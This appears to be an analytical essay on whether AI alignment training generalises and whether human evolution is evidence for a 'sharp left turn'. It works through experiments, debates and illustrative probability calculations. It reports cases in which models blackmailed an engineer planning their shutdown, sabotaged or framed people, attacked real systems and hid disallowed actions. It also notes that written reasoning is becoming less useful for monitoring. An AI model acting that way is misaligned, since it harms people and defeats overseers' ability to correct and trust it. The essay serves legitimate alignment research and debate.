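Experiments on current models can test whether alignment training affects behaviour in situations unlike those it covered. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the most detailed ones. They use fictional dilemmas in which an AI acts on its own with software tools and can protect itself or its goal by doing something unethical. In one, the AI learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, and it can use this for blackmail. Models from several companies, including Anthropic's Claude 4 family, sometimes blackmailed the engineer.

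Kutasov and colleagues think the main cause was a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations without tools, so in these scenarios the model fell back on what it had learned from pretraining text, which includes many stories about AI systems that turn on people. It behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

This looks like a small version of what Soares predicts, since the model could use tools competently in a setting where its good behaviour had not carried over. But developers also train models to use tools, so the model may have been trained in the skill in that setting but not in the good behaviour. In that case, the failure is evidence of uneven training more than of a deep difference between ability and alignment.

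The researchers then tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4. The rates below are averages across scenarios involving blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Rate of misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
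| More examples with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice resembled the test least, since it involved no tools and the user faced the dilemma. Yet it worked as well as 28 times as much text about dilemmas closer to the test, and it did better on a broader audit of the model's behaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The rate was 19% without the final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave).

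Training only on the test scenarios made the blackmail score misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model with broader training. Developers who looked only at the blackmail score would have thought the two models about equally safe. OpenMind makes a similar mistake in Soares's story, but here other tests revealed the difference between the models.

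In another experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefit of the documents also lasted through later reinforcement learning. This is relevant to a sharp left turn because Soares expects further development to undo earlier alignment. But the reinforcement learning used tasks designed to make the model harmless, so the experiment didn't test whether alignment survives training that greatly increases ability.

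Anthropic has used these methods on every main model since Opus 4.5 and seen improvements, so the methods have kept working through some ordinary growth in ability. Kutasov and colleagues say they lack systematic evidence on how the methods scale and have not solved the alignment of superintelligent AI. Their results refute the idea that alignment training can only produce narrow habits, but do not show what would happen to an AI that kept learning by itself for months.

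OpenAI has found mixed evidence on how far alignment training generalizes. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an attempt to improve a model by training it on documents about aligned AI between pretraining and the later stages. The documents affected the model's behaviour on tests similar to the training, but the effect shrank as the tests became less similar. On more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents had described aligned or misaligned AI. In a separate experiment, OpenAI added a small amount of reinforcement learning on traits such as concern for human welfare, in settings from health to engineering. The model became more truthful and more open to correction, and it improved on dozens of other evaluations, including tests of deception.

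These results may differ from Anthropic's because of the models, the documents or the tests. Similar methods can succeed in one case and fail in another. This matters for the dispute with Soares because developers could predict more about the next model from the current one if alignment always carried over, or never did.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report a result that fits Soares's description of the goal as a free parameter. They gave two models documents describing different intended values, then trained both on identical examples of good behaviour. The models generalised from those examples to different values. The examples did not determine the values, much as Soares would expect, but the developers could set them through the documents. Soares and his critics disagree about whether values set this way would hold in a far more capable system.

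Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives a less encouraging summary of recent experience at Anthropic. He writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. The need to investigate such incidents is one reason Lindsey's team, which studies the internal workings of models, has changed its priorities.

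Lindsey's assessment is compatible with Kutasov's results, because some methods can carry over well even if most do not. It is limited evidence for a sharp left turn, because Lindsey describes training that never spread beyond a narrow context. Only alignment that worked broadly and then collapsed as ability grew would confirm Soares's prediction. But Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model. If this continues, developers may have more trouble noticing a collapse just as it becomes more dangerous.

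Good behaviour in current models doesn't settle the matter either. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger called most current language models "pretty well aligned". He said he would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want on full reflection over what a median human would want, though he thought it a close call. But he remained very worried about future systems.

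A more direct test would be to take a model with well-measured alignment, make it much more capable by a method unrelated to alignment, and measure its alignment again. Pope proposed a similar test in 2023, in which one picks an alignment technique and a capability technique at random and checks whether the second undermines the first. Developers could repeat the test with larger gains in ability and longer periods of unsupervised learning. If alignment held each time, that would be some evidence against Soares's view, though not proof that the next step was safe. Soares has said that he might change his mind if AI passed certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn, though he could not specify those thresholds in advance.

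## How much the human case is worth if determination is partial

The selection process, the outer objective, what the optimiser changes and inductive bias all affect the goals a system ends up with, but none of them determines those goals alone. The fairest version of the argument from human evolution therefore combines all four.

### A joint rule

A determinant can have several parts. Davies gives the example of student athletes, whose school, year, sport and sex together determine who coaches them and whether they have to do sit-ups. Their sport alone would not be enough. A similar rule for motivation would be:

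*Any two systems that are alike in selection process, outer objective, what the optimiser changes, inductive bias and environment are also alike in whether they pursue their outer objective as such.*

"Environment" here means the conditions a system meets both during and after training. The rule is plausible because it includes nearly everything that could make two systems differ. Chance can still make them differ, as it did with McCoy's copies of BERT, so the rule may have exceptions, but we could reasonably expect high uniformity.

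The more detailed determinant makes constancy easier to believe, but humans and AI no longer match.

| Part of the determinant | Humans | A language model |
|---|---|---|
| Selection process | Natural selection | Gradient descent, with developers who test and retrain |
| Outer objective | Inclusive genetic fitness | Predicting text, then giving answers that graders score highly |
| What the optimiser changes | A genome, from which a brain grows and then learns | The network's own weights |
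| Inductive bias | Genes and development, with no concept of fitness | Usually a transformer, with concepts learned from human writing |
| Environment | Foraging groups, then industrial society | Chosen text and tasks, then whatever users ask for |

The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* adds that training can specify the desired result in more detail than evolution does. Natural selection measures only which genes become more common, whereas developers can train a network on billions of examples of the output they want. She expects such detailed supervision to make unintended drives less likely. This is probably true in situations like those in the examples, but the examples don't constrain what the network does elsewhere.

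A defender of the evolution argument can reply that many of the differences in the table may not matter, because humans and AI share some more abstract features that may be enough to settle the outcome. A blind process adjusted both according to a score, both probably have some preference for simple solutions, and both may end up with far more options than they had when the process shaped them. Nobody knows whether these features are enough, but we can work out how much the human case is worth at different levels of confidence that they are.

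### The calculation

Let d be the probability that the shared features determine whether a system pursues its outer objective as such. Let p be the probability of a mismatch in AI, meaning that the AI does not pursue its objective as such, before we consider humans. If the shared features do determine the outcome, AI will turn out as humans did, so a mismatch is certain. If they don't, and the two cases are otherwise independent, the human case makes no difference and the probability stays at p. Weighting the two possibilities gives

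probability of a mismatch = d × 1 + (1 − d) × p = d + (1 − d)p

The figures below are illustrations, not estimates.

| d | Result if p = 0.5 | Result if p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.96 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.99 |

The human case raises the probability of a mismatch by d(1 − p), so it makes the most difference to someone who is confident of the rule (high d) but had little reason to expect a mismatch (low p). Raising that probability from 0.5 to 0.95 on the human case alone requires a d of 0.9.

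The formula also assumes that the human mismatch was equally likely whether or not the rule is true, so observing it leaves d unchanged. This may be too generous to the argument. If humans lack a desire for fitness because their ancestors had no concept of it, we should have expected a mismatch even without the rule. Suppose a human mismatch was certain if the rule is false and had a 50% chance if it is true. Observing the mismatch then lowers d from 0.2 to about 0.11, and the final result from 0.6 to about 0.56.

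### Why humans cannot supply d

The obvious way to estimate d is to measure uniformity, but that requires pairs of cases, and humans are only one case. Even a second case would help little. Suppose we want to know whether matching systems agree 90% of the time or 50%. One pair that agreed would favour the higher figure by 1.8 to 1. Five independent pairs that all agreed would favour it by about 19 to 1, because the chance of all five agreeing is 59% if the rate is 90% and 3% if it is 50%.

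Someone who meets one person from an unfamiliar country can reasonably guess what language the next person from there will speak. As Davies explains, this confidence comes from experience of other countries, where most people share a language. Confidence in d must likewise come from cases other than humans.

Trained networks are the most obvious such cases, and they suggest that d is low. The CoinRun agents all had the abstract features that humans and AI share, yet some went for the coin in new levels and others ran past it, so those features didn't determine which agents pursued the coin. A defender can still argue that these features determine the outcome in systems with general intelligence, but would need a reason to think so.

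We can also test the comparison with evolution by asking whether it has predicted anything else about AI. The online discussion *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* lists some parallels. For instance, species often lose structures that are useless in a new environment, and networks often lose abilities when developers train them on a new task. Ordinary bacteria outcompete antibiotic-resistant ones when no antibiotics are present, and networks trained to withstand malicious inputs generally perform worse overall.

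A critic in the discussion replies that such parallels are easy to find afterwards and that a useful analogy should predict something. The critic knows of no advance in deep learning that evolution inspired, whereas the brain has inspired several, including replaying stored experiences during training. The critic also objects that developers usually lower the learning rate as training goes on, which evolution doesn't do. The analogy's defender answers that more complex organisms generally have lower mutation rates, so a clever person might have predicted the practice.

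Even an excellent record on such matters would raise d only slightly, because a feature that determines one property need not determine another. Forgetting an old task, for example, has no obvious connection with wanting a high score.

### Pope's case for zero

Pope's story about EVO-Inc., a carmaker that uses landmines as hubcaps, is an argument that d is zero. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* draws from it the general rule that if we understand what caused an outcome in one case, and that cause is absent from another, the first case gives us no reason to expect the same outcome in the second. Pope thinks the first case shouldn't even serve as an illustration, because it can mislead. Engineers who studied EVO-Inc.'s crashes might put armour between the driver and the wheels, which wouldn't stop a fuel tank from catching fire.

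Pope argues that to recreate evolution's pitfalls, AI developers would have to build an inner learner whose training signal left out human values, give it billions of times as much optimisation as the outer process, and let it run without supervision. Pope considers this a terrible plan even for someone who cares only about making AI more capable.

Pope has also explained the disagreement about the sharp left turn in terms of probability. On Pope's reading, Soares thinks the human jump in ability was almost certain if optimisers generally tend to produce such jumps, and almost impossible otherwise. Pope thinks it was almost certain either way, because human culture would have produced it without any general tendency. Suppose someone gave the general tendency a 20% chance before learning about humans. Learning about the human jump would raise this to nearly 100% on Soares's assumptions and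 leave it at 20% on Pope's. If the jump had a 50% chance without the general tendency, the estimate would rise to about 33%.

Human evolution and AI training can even share causes without one being a guide to the other. In both, a stronger optimiser that runs for longer makes more progress. This predicts continued improvement in AI as training uses more computing power, but a sudden jump in human evolution, because culture abruptly gave people a way to keep what their brains had been learning all along.

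### Mowshowitz's reply

Mowshowitz objects that Pope's standard would rule out most arguments from reference classes, which are groups of past cases used to judge a new one. Earlier building projects are useful for estimating how long a new one will take, even though the estimator usually knows why some of them ran late and that the new project won't have exactly the same problems. Mowshowitz even thinks there is something to learn from EVO-Inc. If a leading carmaker really had used landmines as hubcaps, we would have reason to doubt that large companies reliably notice obvious dangers.

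Pope replies that space clowns and human companies make mistakes for different reasons. Pope sees nothing unusual in two cases being unrelated, since most pairs of facts are. The pattern of dust on a pillow, for example, is no guide to North Korea's nuclear programme.

Building projects show a limit of Pope's rule. Earlier projects help us predict delays in a new one because we don't know everything that delays construction, and the new project may share some of the causes we have missed. A reference class loses this use only when we understand the mechanism completely, as we do with the landmines in Pope's story but not with human evolution.

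Mowshowitz also asks us to imagine that civilisation had developed steadily over millions of years and that people consciously tried to maximise their genetic fitness. He thinks it would then be crazy not to change our expectations about AI. If that outcome would have been reassuring, the actual one must be at least slightly worrying. The formula gives the same result. With p = 0.5 and d = 0.2, humans who pursued fitness would have lowered the probability of a mismatch in AI to 0.4, while actual humans raise it to 0.6.

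Pope answers that such a world is almost impossible and that living in it would invalidate nearly all of Pope's models of how optimisers gain abilities. On this view, the imagined outcome would have been evidence about AI, but the actual outcome can be only weak evidence because it was so strongly expected. For example, someone might have been 99% sure in advance that humans would turn out as they did, and have thought a mismatch in AI had a 50% chance. Even if the opposite human outcome would have lowered that chance to zero, observing the actual outcome could raise it to only about 50.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.99).

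"No evidence" is therefore slightly too strong, but "almost no evidence" is a reasonable position for someone who is nearly certain of Pope's explanation. Kulveit's doubts about the role of culture are one reason to be less certain. Suppose d is zero if Pope is right about the mechanism and right that AI lacks it, and 0.5 otherwise. Someone who is 90% sure Pope is right should set d at 0.05, which raises p from 0.5 to 0.525. Someone who is 50% sure should set d at 0.25, which raises p to 0.625.

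### Precedent or theory

Yudkowsky appeals to both precedent and theory in "AGI Ruin", on MIRI's website. He calls humans "our one data point" for an outer optimiser that produced general intelligence. He also says there are "deep theoretical reasons" to expect the same result, because a search with limited resources will first find systems that score well without aiming at the score.

The non-redundancy test makes it difficult to gain much from both the theory and the human case. If the theory already puts p at 0.95, the human case can add at most 0.05, even if d is 1. If the theory is wrong, the human case can't provide the missing support for d.

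*IABIED Book Review*, published in January 2026, offers an explanation of Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence that doesn't rely on the human case. Someone who buys a lottery ticket can be almost sure of losing without knowing which number will win. If only a tiny share of possible goals would be good for humanity, and developers can't precisely control which goals an AI ends up with, similar confidence that its goals will be bad for humanity might be justified. The argument depends on those two premises, so it would be just as strong if humans had turned out to care about nothing but fitness. It also concerns whether an AI's goals suit humanity, not whether the AI pursues its training objective.

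The human case could still help test a theory that someone only half believes. Suppose the chance of a mismatch between human goals and fitness is 95% under that theory and 50% under a rival. Someone who had thought the two theories equally likely should, after seeing the mismatch, give the first a probability of about 66%. But this works only if the prediction didn't come from the human case. Yudkowsky had explained why humans don't pursue fitness 15 years before he wrote "AGI Ruin", so his theory's success with humans is weak support for it.

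### Humans as an existence proof

Even without a determination rule, the human case can prove that something is possible, because a single counterexample refutes a universal claim. In *The Standard Analogy*, the pessimist uses humans as a counterexample to what he calls the "naïve mirroring expectation", the belief that a system trained on a reward will pursue that reward. The optimist immediately agrees that this would be dumb to believe, and she doesn't believe it. She thinks different kinds of training produce different motivations, and that developers can learn which produce which.

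One participant in the discussion about predictive power says this was the original purpose of the comparison. The participant considers the point obviously true, though apparently not everyone accepts it without an example.

AI research now has its own examples of a gap between training objective and learned motivation. *IABIED Book Review* describes the CoinRun experiment as a real case of the problem and calls it unfortunate that Yudkowsky and Soares's book doesn't seem to mention such cases. An agent that runs past the coin shows that gradient descent can produce this gap, whether or not gradient descent resembles evolution. Unlike CoinRun, the human case shows that the gap can persist in a creature intelligent enough to understand what selection favoured.

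Some defenders of the book say it uses the human case only to show that the link between training and preferences is complicated. The book adds that some of these complications will be hard to notice or fix, and that others will appear only after an AI has reflected on its goals or built other AIs. If this is the argument, a low value of d does little to weaken it. But most of the case for catastrophe then depends on whether developers can find and correct faults in AI, and human evolution is no guide to that because nobody was supervising it.

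### Analogy against direct evidence

Direct evidence about AI can easily outweigh the human case. Suppose researchers observe something that is one-twentieth as likely if there is a mismatch as it is if the AI pursues its training objective as such. With p = 0.5, the odds of a mismatch start at 1 to 1 and fall to 1 to 20, a probability of about 5%. If we first take account of the human case with d = 0.2, the odds start at 3 to 2 and fall to 3 to 40, or about 7%. With d = 0.8 the result would be about 31%, so the human case would still matter to someone confident of the rule.

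These numbers are again only illustrations, and real evidence may well favour a mismatch. Pope thinks training almost never gives a network the goal of maximising its objective. If the observation favoured a mismatch by 20 to 1, the probability of a mismatch would be about 95% without the human case and 97% with it at d = 0.2. The human case makes little difference in either direction.

A critic of the evolution argument made a similar point in January 2026 with an example about war. Someone who knows nothing about the next war might estimate its casualties from the average of all past wars, but almost any direct evidence about that war will be a better guide. The critic accepts that a broad comparison with evolution may have been a reasonable part of a best guess in 2005. But researchers can now observe how AI systems trained in various ways behave in unfamiliar situations, and the critic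 considers even poor evidence of this kind much better than the comparison.

The critic in the discussion about predictive power says that even a little knowledge of deep learning "screens off" the comparison, meaning that the comparison adds nothing for someone who has that knowledge. Similarly, knowing a brother's height helps us predict how tall a boy will grow, but it is irrelevant once the boy has grown up and we have measured him. One reason the critic gives is that what is simple for evolution differs from what is simple for deep learning. A small mutation can start a very long chain of events in a growing body, whereas a network has to reach its answer in relatively few successive steps. Another participant agrees that enough detail would screen off the comparison but doubts that researchers have enough yet.

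This doubt matters because the direct evidence comes from current AI, while the predictions that worry Yudkowsky and Soares are about far more capable systems. Applying that evidence to those systems also requires an inference from one kind of system to another. Mowshowitz complains that people who treat tests on current systems as a guide to dangerous ones assume what they need to prove. Yudkowsky similarly accuses his critics of relying on cases in which no general intelligence appeared and neglecting the only one in which it did.

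To include this doubt in the calculation, suppose there is a 50% chance that the 20 to 1 evidence carries over to a later system and a 50% chance that it is irrelevant. Without humans, the probability of a mismatch is then the average of 5% and 50%, or about 27%. With humans at d = 0.2, it is the average of 7% and 60%, or about 33%. The human case adds about six percentage points instead of two, so it is worth more to people who think current AI is a poor guide to future AI.

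Current AI is probably a better guide to later AI than humans are. If developers keep using similar methods, later systems will share with current ones an optimiser that changes weights, training text written by people, and perhaps much of their architecture. The main extra similarity between humans and later systems is general intelligence, and this advantage is shrinking as AI becomes more general. Claude-based systems have already outperformed experienced researchers at correcting measurable faults in other models. Researchers can also compare each new model with the previous one to measure how often findings about one model hold for the next.
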